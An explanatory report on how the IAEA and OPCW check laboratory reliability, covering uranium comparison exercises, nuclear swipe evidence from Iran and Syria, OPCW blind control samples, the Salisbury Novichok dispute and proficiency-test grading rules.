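The IAEA regularly runs comparison exercises, in which laboratories measure the same material and the organisers compare their results. It also encourages members to join exercises that others run. One was NUSIMEP-8, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised in 2012 and 2013. *NUSIMEP-8* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) gives the results in unusual detail.

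The organisers dissolved reactor fuel containing uranium and plutonium, added natural uranium, and diluted the mixture until each gram contained about ten billionths of a gram of uranium and a hundredth as much plutonium. Each participant received a small ampoule and had to measure the isotope ratios without knowing the right answers. Nineteen participants reported results, ten of them network laboratories.

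The organisers scored each result with a formula:

z = (laboratory's result − correct value) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation that the organisers allowed, based on the IAEA's quality goals. A z score between −2 and 2 was satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction was questionable, and one beyond 3 was unsatisfactory. The correct ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 was 0.0068092, and σ was 0.5% of that, or about 0.000034. A laboratory that reported 0.0069000 would have had a questionable score of 2.7.

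| Isotopes compared | Results scored | Largest error still satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | 15 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Plutonium-242 to plutonium-239 | 13 | 10% | 85% | 8% |
| Plutonium-241 to plutonium-239 | 11 | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| Uranium-234 to uranium-238 | 16 | 10% | 75% | 13% |
| Uranium-235 to uranium-238 | 17 | 1% | 41% | 53% |
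| Uranium-236 to uranium-238 | 11 | 10% | 18% | 64% |

The plutonium results are good. More than half the participants failed on the uranium-235 ratio, which shows enrichment, partly because the limit was ten times stricter than for the other ratios. A laboratory that only just failed had the ratio wrong by 1.5%, so it would report uranium enriched to 60% as somewhere between 59.6% and 60.4%. An error of that size is too small to make reactor fuel look like bomb material.

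The organisers may have caused some of the trouble. An error in their chemistry prevented them from checking that the uranium was the same in every ampoule, although experienced participants did reproduce the expected values. The uranium-236 scores mean very little because the organisers' reference value had an uncertainty of about 50%.

The scores also mix the ten network laboratories with nine others, one of them from the clinical field. The network probably did better than the rest, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the published percentages because Jakopič and colleagues did not disclose which results came from which laboratory.

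The organisers also scored whether each measurement's actual error was consistent with the uncertainty the laboratory had stated, and these results are more worrying. For uranium-235, 41% were unsatisfactory. Evaluators use the stated uncertainty to judge whether two laboratories really disagree, so a laboratory that understates it can cause a dispute over a difference that is only measurement error.

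A later exercise, NUSIMEP-9, more closely resembled the analysis of real swipes. Each laboratory received a small disc carrying several thousand uranium particles, each about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and measured ten of them. *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) reports that thirty laboratories registered. Entry cost only €600 (Joint Research Centre, *NUSIMEP-9*, 2018).

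But the participants knew they were being tested, and they had to measure particles from the main population, which all had the same composition. On a real swipe, the important particle may be the only one of its kind among thousands, and a laboratory could do well in this exercise without being much good at finding it.

The IAEA can deal with the last problem by hiding control swipes among the coded ones. The IAEA says convincing controls are expensive and difficult to make, and it depends on member states for help. In 2022 its own laboratory and the US Department of Energy made the control swipes for bulk analysis, while programmes in France, Germany, the United States and the European Commission worked on particles.

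Several of these suppliers also run laboratories that analyse real swipes. A country that makes the controls could, in principle, tell its own analysts how to recognise them. The IAEA's laboratory checks reference particles before using them, which protects against badly made controls but not against leaks. Mixing controls from several suppliers would help protect against leaks.

### Iran's enriched particles

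In 2003 IAEA inspectors took swipes at a pilot enrichment plant that was just starting up at Natanz, in central Iran. In August the agency reported to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, that some of the swipes carried particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared no such material, and these few particles became important evidence in a dispute.

Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. This contradicted its earlier statement to the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help. The laboratory results had forced Iran to change its account before anyone had established where the uranium came from.

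Inspectors had also asked to take swipes at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused until August, and by then it had made considerable changes to the building. The swipes still picked up enriched uranium. Iran admitted in October that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium, and the Board learned of the swipe results in November.

The argument over where the uranium came from lasted much longer. Either Iran had secretly produced highly enriched uranium, or someone else had and the dust had arrived on imported equipment. Measuring a particle's enrichment, however accurately, cannot show which explanation is right, so the IAEA needed swipes from the supplier's equipment to compare with those from Iran.

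The parts had come from Pakistan through a black-market network. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA examine some of its own centrifuge components, and that September the agency told its Board that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched uranium. It could not reach a firm conclusion about all of the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium.

The same system of analysis first exposed a false statement by Iran and then supported Iran's main defence. This makes it unlikely that Western laboratories were producing whatever evidence their governments wanted. However, the agency needed two years and the cooperation of a third country to reach the second finding.

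### Syria's natural uranium

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The United States later said it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor. By the time IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up another building.

The inspectors took swipe samples anyway. In November the IAEA told its Board that laboratories had found a significant number of natural (unenriched) uranium particles, and that the uranium had been chemically processed. The processing meant that the particles could not have been dust blown in from the surrounding desert.

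Syria said that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. The measurements were a good test of this explanation because weapons makers use depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and typically contains 0.2% or 0.3% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. A laboratory could be wrong by far more than the NUSIMEP-8 limit and still tell the two apart. In February 2009 the IAEA judged the missile explanation improbable, because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with it.

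Ruling out the missiles did not prove that there had been a reactor. The IAEA wanted to return and take samples from the rubble, but Syria refused. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, relying on satellite images and other information as well as the swipes. The Board then found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and they did not have to dispute any of the measurements to do so.

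The agency was still investigating in September 2025, when it reported finding particles of processed natural uranium at another Syrian site that may have been connected with Dair Alzour. Syria's new government let inspectors in but told them it had no information that could explain the particles.

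## How the OPCW splits samples and has them analysed blind

The OPCW's rules require every sample that leaves an inspected site for analysis to go to at least two laboratories, which normally receive portions of the same material. The IAEA, by contrast, can choose whether to send swipes from one site to a second laboratory.

### What the treaty requires

Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible. The inspected state may watch the analysis and keep a portion of every sample.

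On site, inspectors mostly use gas chromatography-mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture into its components and breaks each one into charged fragments. Inspectors then look for a match between the fragments' masses and a database of more than 5,000 compounds. If a company is worried about its trade secrets, inspectors can run the software in a restricted mode that displays only the chemicals relevant to the inspection. According to an OPCW poster on sampling, this can stop chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains.

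If inspectors think it necessary to send samples out for analysis, the samples "shall be analysed in at least two designated laboratories". The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, has the main responsibility for keeping the samples secure and intact, certifies the laboratories, and selects those that will work on each case. One official is therefore answerable for a sample even while chemists who work for national governments are analysing it.

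These rules apply to inspections, but the OPCW also used at least two laboratories when Britain asked for technical help in 2018 and when Ukraine asked for it over the grenades at Mariivka.

### From the site to the laboratories

According to the poster, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, the inspectors use two on site, and the other five are for off-site laboratories. A typical soil sample weighs 250 grams, while 2.5 millilitres is enough of a liquid that may be a warfare agent.

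Soil is harder to split evenly than a well-mixed liquid, because one spoonful may contain a droplet of nerve agent that the next one lacks. Chemists can get round this by washing the chemicals out of the soil with a solvent and dividing the resulting liquid, called an extract. This is easier to do in a laboratory than in a war zone. After the 2013 nerve agent attack near Damascus, the OPCW's laboratory did all the splitting and extracting, according to *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg, 2014), a talk to diplomats by the laboratory's head.

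The OPCW rehearsed the whole procedure in early 2003, and its *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes the rehearsal in unusual detail. A laboratory in Singapore acted as the inspected site and prepared an organic liquid. The exercise leader split the liquid into vials, sealed them, packed them in a transport container and described their appearance to the OPCW's laboratory over a secure telephone line. Staff there could start making look-alikes before the real sample arrived.

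The container flew to Luxembourg because no suitable carrier was flying to the Netherlands. It reached the OPCW's laboratory by road after midnight. In the morning, staff checked the seals and weighed the five vials. A change in weight would have suggested that someone had added or removed liquid, even if the seals looked intact. Staff put two vials in a secure archive as spares.

Each of the other three went into a new container with two vials made by the laboratory. One held a control sample, to which staff had added a known amount of a chemical covered by the treaty, or of a breakdown product of one. The other held a matrix blank, the same kind of liquid without any such chemical. Staff had made all three vials look alike and had tested the control and the blank with three techniques. They tested both again five days after the containers left to check whether the chemicals had changed.

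The containers went to government laboratories in Britain and the United States and to a laboratory in South Africa. Bad weather held up the British delivery overnight, and a missing airport clearance delayed the American one by three days. Airlines and individual pilots may refuse to carry such cargo.

The laboratories had 14 days to report. The OPCW says all three met the deadline, although its chronology shows gaps of 11, 17 and 18 days between the handover of the samples and the delivery of the reports to the Director-General. Carrying the reports to The Hague may have taken some of the extra time. The last report arrived 27 days after the leader had split the sample. The treaty's general rules give inspectors 10 days after an inspection to prepare their final report, and 30 days to submit it to the Director-General with the inspected state's comments. If an inspection ended on the day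 of the split, results that took 27 days would arrive after the first deadline and only three days before the second.

### What each control detects

Laboratories receive real samples the same way. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report by the American participant, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a set of three unidentified containers holding the sample, a control and a blank, each used to check something different.

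| Container | Correct report | What a wrong report would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The chemical that the OPCW added | The laboratory can miss things, so its failure to find anything in the real sample means little |
| Matrix blank | No treaty-relevant chemicals | Something contaminated the set or the equipment, so a positive result from the real sample is doubtful |
| Real sample | Unknown in advance | Only another laboratory's result can show a problem |

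Laboratories also run their own control, called a method blank, which analysts prepare in the same way as the samples (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*). Any chemical found in the method blank came from the laboratory's own glassware or solvents. If a chemical appears in the OPCW's blank but not in the method blank, the contamination probably happened earlier or in the handling of that vial.

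The controls are better at catching mistakes than at catching a dishonest laboratory. Suppose an analyst wants to hide a nerve agent and finds suspicious chemicals in two of the three vials. If both seem equally likely to be the real sample, the analyst has to guess, and a wrong guess means failing the control. But, as with the IAEA's swipes, the analyst may be able to tell from the news. If a government has already named the poison, the vial that contains it is almost certainly the real sample.

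The OPCW could make guessing harder by adding the suspected poison to the control as well, but it may not have a supply if the poison is rare or new.

Blood and urine are harder to analyse blind. Gregg explains that soil, water and similar samples usually contain more than one part per million of the chemical of interest, which is enough for chemists to survey everything in the sample without knowing what they are looking for. Samples from victims usually contain less than five parts per billion, at least 200 times less, so chemists have to look for particular substances. Someone has to tell them which ones, or they have to work it out themselves, and either way they know more about the case than a strictly blind analyst should.

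### When the laboratories disagree

In the 2003 exercise, all three laboratories identified the control chemical and none reported anything in the blank. They also found the same treaty-listed chemical in the real sample. One laboratory reported a second listed chemical, which it detected only after greatly concentrating the liquid.

The OPCW did not treat this as a serious conflict. It had set a reporting limit of 1 to 10 parts per million, and the extra chemical was presumably present below that. But in a real case, one laboratory's unusually careful work could produce the only evidence of a banned chemical, and the accused state would point out that the others had not found it.

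Part II of the treaty annex has no rule for breaking a tie between laboratories. The secretariat has to compile their results and include them in the inspection report, with details of the equipment and methods used. If the report contains uncertainties, the Director-General has to ask the inspected state for clarification. If the uncertainties remain, the matter goes to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states.

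If one laboratory finds sarin and the other finds nothing, the secretariat can first check whether the second also failed to detect the chemical in its control sample. If both laboratories got their controls right, it can send a spare portion of the sample to a third, since the treaty requires "at least" two laboratories and inspectors set aside five portions.

A third laboratory would have to act fairly quickly. The OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), written by a board of outside scientists, recommends analysing wipes within a month of collection. Soil in a freezer should last about six months. If the laboratory starts late, it might find only breakdown products, or nothing at all if the sample held very little of the chemical at first. The delay would then make its result appear to contradict the first laboratory's.

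### Whether a state in the dispute can test the sample

Nothing in Part II excludes the laboratories of states involved in a dispute. A state may refuse a proposed inspector without giving a reason, as long as it does so before the OPCW notifies it of an inspection, but it has no such right to refuse a laboratory, because the Director-General chooses the laboratories.

The difference matters because several countries likely to be in a dispute have designated laboratories. In May 2014 there were 21 designated laboratories in 17 countries, including Britain, China, India, Iran, Russia and the United States. A sensible Director-General would not send samples to a laboratory in the accusing or the accused country, and Directors-General may always have avoided doing so. Outsiders cannot check, because the OPCW does not tell even its own member states which laboratories it chose.

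A published rule against using those laboratories would let the OPCW reassure its members without naming the ones it used. The rule would shorten the list of candidates and so make the chosen laboratories slightly easier to guess, but that seems a minor drawback. How well a second laboratory protects against a partisan first one depends on which governments own the remaining laboratories.

### What the OPCW's own laboratory does

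Staff at the OPCW's laboratory receive, store and split the samples and make the controls. Designated laboratories carry out the analysis and report their results. In the 2003 exercise, the OPCW laboratory's staff then compared those reports. Two of the OPCW's chemists, Blum and Mamidanna, wrote in 2014 that the organisation relied on these partner laboratories for off-site analysis, which was especially important in politically sensitive missions.

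This arrangement makes it hard for the secretariat to invent a result, because at least two outside laboratories would have to report the same false finding. The secretariat could still swap a sample before sending it out, or misidentify the vials afterwards. The inspected state can guard against this by testing the portion it keeps and complaining if the result differs.

Physical security matters for the same reason. For the 2003 exercise, the laboratory put tamper-evident seals on its windows and emergency exits, installed cameras and let no one enter the sample archive alone. The exercise still exposed weaknesses, and the OPCW concluded that in a real case it would need guards day and night.

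In 2023 the OPCW replaced its laboratory with a larger one outside The Hague, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology. The Centre has better facilities, but the same laboratories still analyse the samples. Bekiroğlu Ataş, who heads a designated laboratory in Türkiye, described the procedure in November 2024. Inspectors bring samples to the Centre, its staff give them new codes and send them out, and two designated laboratories analyse them and report their results. The OPCW followed this procedure with the Ukrainian grenades a few months later.

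The Centre could not take over the analysis alone, because the treaty would still require a second laboratory even if the OPCW designated its own. The Centre's staff would also be testing themselves with controls they had made.

The OPCW is instead looking to the network for new skills. *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by a temporary group of OPCW advisers, considers ways to determine how a poison was made, or whether samples from two attacks came from the same batch. It found that the designated laboratories and the wider scientific community already had many of the necessary skills, and recommended building on them.

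This kind of work would be harder to keep blind. A laboratory can identify sarin without knowing where it came from, but an analyst comparing the impurities in two samples benefits from knowing how they were collected and stored. The advisers stress continuous two-way communication between investigators and laboratories, but analysts who hear more from investigators also learn more about which answer each government wants.

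### The Salisbury control sample

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. It also poisoned his daughter Yulia and a police officer. Britain identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, and blamed Russia. Russia denied involvement. McLeish records in *The Skripal case* that the same chemical poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury that June, and that one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

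Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) reports that OPCW experts collected samples from the places where the Skripals had reportedly come into contact with the poison, and from all three victims. They sealed the samples and brought them to the OPCW's laboratory on 23 March. Staff split them in front of a British expert, who received a portion of each. Two designated laboratories then analysed the environmental samples, and two others analysed the samples from the victims.

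On 12 April the OPCW reported that the results confirmed the British identification. Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, named one of the laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland, in a speech. He said it had found traces of BZ and of the chemicals used to make it. BZ is a drug that temporarily disorients people, and the United States once studied it as a weapon. Lavrov said Britain and other NATO countries had also had it, while the Soviet Union and Russia had not. *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, disputes this last claim and says the Soviet Union had its own variant.

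Lavrov acknowledged that the laboratory had also found A-234, a Novichok agent, but argued that the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, Russia asked the OPCW why its report left out the Swiss findings.

The OPCW answered on 18 April, when Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, told the Executive Council that the chemical in question was 3Q, a precursor, or ingredient, of BZ (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018). He said that the OPCW's laboratory had put 3Q in the control sample and that two designated laboratories had duly reported it. The OPCW's report reflected their findings, he said, and the chemical had nothing to do with what the team had collected in Salisbury.

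The two sides agreed that the laboratory had found a BZ-related chemical, but disagreed about which vial it came from and whether it was BZ itself or only the precursor.

The OPCW's account is much more convincing. The OPCW had described sending out such controls fifteen years earlier, so it did not invent the practice to explain an awkward result. Its account also explains why a laboratory would report two unrelated chemical weapons substances in one set of vials. If Lavrov was quoting a real laboratory report, he may have quoted part of it accurately. The laboratory did not know which vial was the control, and neither would anyone who had its report but not the OPCW's key. Lavrov's claim that the Swiss had found BZ itself is harder to explain in this way.

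But outsiders have to trust the OPCW about what was in the control. The OPCW could make its claim easier to check by giving several member states a sealed list of each control's contents before it sends out the vials. If a dispute followed, those states could open the list together.

The choice of control also caused political trouble. A good control contains a chemical that laboratories should recognise as relevant to the treaty, so a leaked control result will usually look incriminating. A chemical less notorious than a BZ precursor might have caused less trouble, but the OPCW cannot avoid the problem altogether.

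### What secrecy cost and what it protected

A spokesman for the Swiss laboratory said its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, according to The Trench. The laboratory wrote on Twitter that only the OPCW could comment on Lavrov's assertion, but that it had no doubt Britain's own laboratory had identified Novichok, Tsoy reported for the news site The Insider. The OPCW had a policy of not answering governments' criticism in public, so Lavrov's version circulated for four days before the Director-General responded.

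It is unclear how Russia got the information. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that Lavrov said it came confidentially from the laboratory. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, adds that he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March. The samples had reached the OPCW only four days earlier, and it was still waiting for results on 4 April, so any such report was probably preliminary.

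The laboratory's name was not a well-kept secret anyway. The Trench notes that the Swiss foreign ministry had all but revealed it on 27 March by telling journalists that it was waiting for the results of investigations before drawing conclusions. There are so few designated laboratories that a small hint can be enough to identify one. Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, found the disclosure alarming because the organisation goes to great lengths to keep the laboratories' identities confidential, according to CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*.

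Russia's more reasonable complaint was that it had not been given the data. Speaking for Russia at the same meeting, Shulgin (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, argued that specialists could reach a final conclusion only by looking at the chemical and spectral analysis, which he said the OPCW had given only to London. Üzümcü said the secretariat did not share the laboratories' full reports with member states because doing so could reveal which laboratories had written them.

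Publishing a laboratory's report could reveal which laboratory wrote it, because the report describes its instruments and methods. The OPCW could probably remove the identifying details and release the measurements with a key to the vials, so that other countries' chemists could judge the results. This would have been useful in 2018, when Lavrov disputed the identity of the chemical.

It might not have satisfied Russia. *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (Nebenzia, 2018) contains a Russian statement to the United Nations that Russia would accept no results unless its own experts took a direct part in all the procedures. The statement also argued that one victim's blood contained the agent in a suspiciously intact form 18 days after the poisoning, and suggested that someone had injected it shortly before the OPCW took the sample. Blanks and controls cannot rule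 this out, because the OPCW's chain of custody began when its team drew the blood and a laboratory can test only the sample it receives.

The procedure also gave Russia no samples to test. Britain received portions because it had invited the OPCW and the samples came from its territory. Keeping a portion protects a state that inspectors visit, but it does little for a state whose agents are accused of an attack abroad. The OPCW could keep an extra sealed portion for a laboratory that both sides accept, although they might never agree on one.

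The laboratories identified the poison, but their results did not show who had made or used it. The OPCW found that the agent was very pure, which left chemists few impurities to trace. The case against Russia depended on other evidence. In December 2025 an independent British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

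### Syria in 2013 and 2025

The procedure can be fast when a case is urgent. After the attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, a United Nations team supported by the OPCW collected samples between 26 and 29 August. The samples reached the OPCW's laboratory late on 30 August, and staff sent them out on 2 and 4 September. According to Gregg, four laboratories, two for environmental samples and two for samples from victims, had sent preliminary results by 10 September. Three days later the team reported that the attackers had used sarin, whereas the comparable work on Iraq's warheads had taken months.

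Scientists later published some of the evidence from Syria. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes how a Dutch and a German laboratory examined tissue from one person who had died. The laboratories used several methods and reached matching results. Other chemists can examine this evidence, unlike the full laboratory reports from Salisbury.

In 2025 designated laboratories found indicators of nerve agents in samples from Syria. An indicator can be a chemical left when the agent breaks down, or an impurity from its production. The OPCW's scientific advisers explained in 2016 how chemists can use these to work out what was once present. Sarin reacts with moisture to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid. Both are evidence of sarin, especially when found with diisopropyl methylphosphonate, an impurity from sarin production. The United Nations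 team had found all three chemicals, as well as sarin, in soil from the 2013 attack.

The first breakdown product points to sarin in particular, but VX and several other nerve agents also break down into methylphosphonic acid. If two laboratories find only methylphosphonic acid, they can be confident that it is there but cannot tell which agent it came from or how long ago someone made that agent.

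## How proficiency tests decide which laboratories are trusted

Splitting a sample between two laboratories is useful only if both are good at chemistry. The OPCW checks this with a proficiency test twice a year and sends real samples only to laboratories that keep doing well. It publishes every participant's name and grade. The organisers of NUSIMEP-8, the uranium exercise, kept secret which laboratory earned which score, so outsiders can judge the OPCW's laboratories much better than the IAEA's.

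### From nomination to results

The 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, followed the usual pattern. A laboratory could take part only if its government nominated it, on a form with the seal of the National Authority, the office that handles the treaty in each member state. In its call for nominations, the OPCW (2025) set a deadline of 26 September and announced that the samples would leave on 24 October. Laboratories that had made mistakes in their previous test first had to explain in writing what had gone wrong and what they had done about it. In total, 25 states nominated 32 laboratories.

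Two of the 32 laboratories helped to run the test. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and sent them out, and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the answers. Preparing samples means adding known substances, called spiking chemicals, to ordinary material such as soil or water, and it takes a lot of work. Dstl, the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, prepared the samples for the 56th test. Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes inventing realistic scenarios and then spending months on quality checks.

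The other participants have to identify the chemicals added to the samples. According to Bekiroğlu Ataş, each receives six containers: two samples, each with a blank and a control like those that accompany real samples. One or two of the added chemicals are often missing from the databases that chemists use to identify compounds. The laboratories have 15 days from receiving the samples to submit their reports, and a Dstl scientist describes working long hours and weekends.

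*OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail the work done for a test in 2000. The soil was full of fuel oil, and the water contained polyethylene glycols, a common group of industrial chemicals. The chemists had to remove these without losing the traces they were looking for. Some of the chemicals added for the test would not pass through the instrument as they were, so the chemists converted them into related compounds that would. When they had a likely identification, they made a little of the suspected chemical themselves and ran it through the same instrument. If both took the same time to pass through and broke into the same fragments, the chemists could be confident of the match.

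To get a good grade, a laboratory has to submit measurements that let someone else check each chemical it names. Two different techniques should agree on each identification. The laboratory does not have to report how much of each chemical is present.

The evaluating laboratory then reviews the reports. For the 58th test, OPCW staff and the participants discussed the preliminary grades on 10 February 2026, and participants had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted their own grades. The OPCW (2026) issued the final results on 19 March, almost five months after the samples went out. A real investigation could not wait that long for an answer, but most of the time was spent grading the reports.

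### How the grades work

The South Korean laboratory had used seven spiking chemicals. They included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water, and diisopropyl methylphosphonate, the impurity from sarin production that the United Nations team found in Syria. The 25 regular participants did as follows:

| Grade | What earns it | Laboratories in the 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every spiking chemical, with sufficient data | 12 |
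| B | All but one | 8 |
| C | More than half | 3 |
| D | Less than half | 2 |
| F | A false positive, an irrelevant chemical, or a late or missing report | 0 |

The two assisting laboratories also received an A each. Another five took the test on a trial basis, to practise without being graded.

Most of the lost marks had little to do with failing to find things. The 25 laboratories could have earned 175 marks between them, one for each chemical. They reported the right chemical 170 times but earned only 147 marks, because in the other 23 cases the evaluators judged the supporting data insufficient. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B had found all seven chemicals. The Hungarian army's laboratory also reported all seven, but it got no marks and a D because it had not documented any of them well enough. (Bekiroğlu Ataş's 2024 account of the grades has a laboratory with no accepted chemicals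 receiving an F. The OPCW revised its evaluation instructions in April 2025, which may explain the difference.)

One compound, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, accounted for nine of the 23 failures. A Malaysian defence laboratory earned its only mark on that compound.

The OPCW has to defend a laboratory's finding to governments that may not want to believe it, and correctly naming a chemical is of little use for that without good evidence. This is a good reason to give the Hungarian chemists no credit for their seven correct answers, though it may seem harsh.

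A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails the whole test, but it loses only one mark for leaving out a doubtful chemical. A chemist who is unsure therefore does better to leave it out. This is probably right for a treaty body, because a false positive in a real case could lead it to accuse an innocent state. But it also trains laboratories to be cautious, which helps a guilty state when the traces are faint. Other things being equal, a positive result from one of these laboratories deserves more confidence than a negative one.

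### From grades to designation

To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited, have taken at least three of the last five tests, and have scored three A's, or two A's and a B, in its three most recent ones, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). This means it can miss only one chemical across those three tests.

That is a demanding standard. Imagine a laboratory that has a 95% chance of identifying and documenting any given chemical, and that takes three tests with seven chemicals each. If the results are independent, its chance of missing no more than one of the 21 is:

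0.95²¹ + 21 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.72

A laboratory with a 95% chance of being right about each chemical would meet the standard less than 75% of the time. With a 99% chance, it would meet the standard 98% of the time.

The rule seems to pick out very good laboratories. Eleven designated laboratories that were not under suspension in March 2026 had taken the 58th test as regular participants. All eleven got full marks, although most could probably have kept their status with a B.

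Porton Down, for example, qualifies under this rule because its last three scores are a B in the 54th test, in 2023, and A's in the 56th and 58th. If it gets a B in its next test, it will still qualify, because the old B will no longer be among the last three. A C would lead to suspension.

But Porton Down prepared the samples for the 56th test, and assisting laboratories receive an A for their work. It has therefore had to identify unknown chemicals only twice in three years of environmental tests. The South Korean and Spanish laboratories that assisted with the 58th test had each scored a B in the 56th. A second B in the 58th, the grade about a third of the regular participants got, would have put them below the standard. There is no sign that either volunteered to avoid this risk, and preparing samples or checking other laboratories' spectra takes expertise. Still, a laboratory with a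 recent B has something to gain from helping to run a test instead of taking it. The OPCW could remove that incentive by letting an assisting laboratory skip a test without giving it a grade.

The March 2026 list has 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, four of them temporarily suspended. Only four have recent ratings that break the rule, so these are presumably the suspended ones:

| Laboratory | Last three ratings, oldest first | Meets the rule? |
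|---|---|---|
| Porton Down, United Kingdom | B, A, A | Yes |
| Agency for Defense Development, South Korea | A, B, A | Yes |
| CBRN Area Control Centre, Poland | A, A, C | No |
| Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | C, C, B | No |
| Ground Self-Defense Force Chemical School, Japan | C, C, B | No |
| CBRN Defense and Ecology Center, Romania | D, C, B | No |

A suspended laboratory keeps its title but receives no real samples until it recovers. If it doesn't, the OPCW can withdraw the designation altogether.

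Recovery can be slow. The Polish laboratory took the 58th test on a trial basis and identified and documented all seven chemicals, but trial results do not count. If it has to meet the same rule to return, it will need three more graded tests before the C is no longer among its last three grades. With two tests a year, that would take until at least mid-2027.

All four of these laboratories got a C in the 57th test, which seems to have been unusually hard. Only two of its 16 regular participants earned an A, according to the OPCW (2025), compared with 12 of 25 in the 58th. This may be partly because many of the best laboratories waited for the 58th. But the OPCW does not adjust the designation rule for difficulty, and a laboratory normally has to take only one of the two tests each year. A competent laboratory can therefore be suspended partly because it took the harder test.

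In a 2015 decision, the OPCW's member states acknowledged that compulsory tests were a significant burden on laboratories busy with real cases, and adopted guidelines that allow exceptions to the yearly requirement. This is sensible, since a test should not delay an investigation. The exceptions create a small confidentiality problem, because anyone who learned which laboratories had been excused could guess which ones had been analysing evidence.

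The March list may be out of date. The OPCW (2025) scheduled the 59th test to begin on 17 April 2026, with a meeting on the preliminary grades on 14 July. A Belgian laboratory was to prepare the samples, and a Chinese one was to help evaluate the results. The results would normally follow within a couple of months of the meeting, but the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of material on chemical and biological weapons lists none in *Documents published in August 2026* or on its page of *OPCW institutional documents* for mid-September to early November. The catalogue is incomplete, so the OPCW may have issued results that it lacks.

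### Blood, urine and toxins

A laboratory that can find nerve agent in soil may be unable to find it in a victim's blood. For its first two decades, the OPCW had no separate designation for analysing biomedical samples. The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) created one, with its own yearly test on blood plasma and urine. DST (2019), the Australian government's defence laboratory, explains that a laboratory must pass two consecutive tests to qualify and again has 15 days for each. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *DST seeks greater role in enforcing chemical weapons ban*, the test samples may contain as little as 4 parts per billion of the chemical, similar to the levels in samples from real victims.

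Even so, most laboratories did very well in the tenth biomedical test, in 2025: 22 of the 24 regular participants got an A and one got a B (OPCW, 2025). Laboratories had to find only four chemicals: two Novichok agents, A-230 and A-232, in plasma, and an acid related to each in urine. A laboratory that recognised one had a good idea of what else to look for, which probably made the test easier than the low concentrations suggest.

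The remaining laboratory, which belongs to the Moroccan police, found none of the four and reported two chemicals that were not there, so it got an F. A few months later it took the 58th environmental test on a trial basis and identified all seven chemicals. These results support the OPCW's decision to designate laboratories separately for the two kinds of work.

Biomedical laboratories also have to do well outside the tests. The OPCW rules on their status list both loss of accreditation and a wrong answer on a control sample in a real case as failures. The control sample is a valuable check because the laboratory doesn't know which container holds it.

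The OPCW is also working towards an official test for toxins made by living things. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is a large protein, so chemists cannot vaporise it and run it through a gas chromatograph as they do with sarin. The OPCW held seven exercises and a trial test on biotoxins between 2016 and 2024, and a second trial, on ricin, ended in March 2026. The OPCW (2026) gave 21 of the 26 regular participants an A, three a B and two a D, and nobody reported a false positive. Participation was voluntary, and the grades did not affect laboratories' environmental and biomedical designations.

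The OPCW's own laboratory prepared the ricin samples and marked the answers without outside help. In the official tests, the laboratory that prepares the samples knows the answers weeks before the other laboratories receive the samples, and could pass the answers to a friendly government. Doing everything in-house removes that risk. It also means more work for the OPCW's staff, and leaves no outside evaluator to reassure participants who suspect the secretariat of favouritism.

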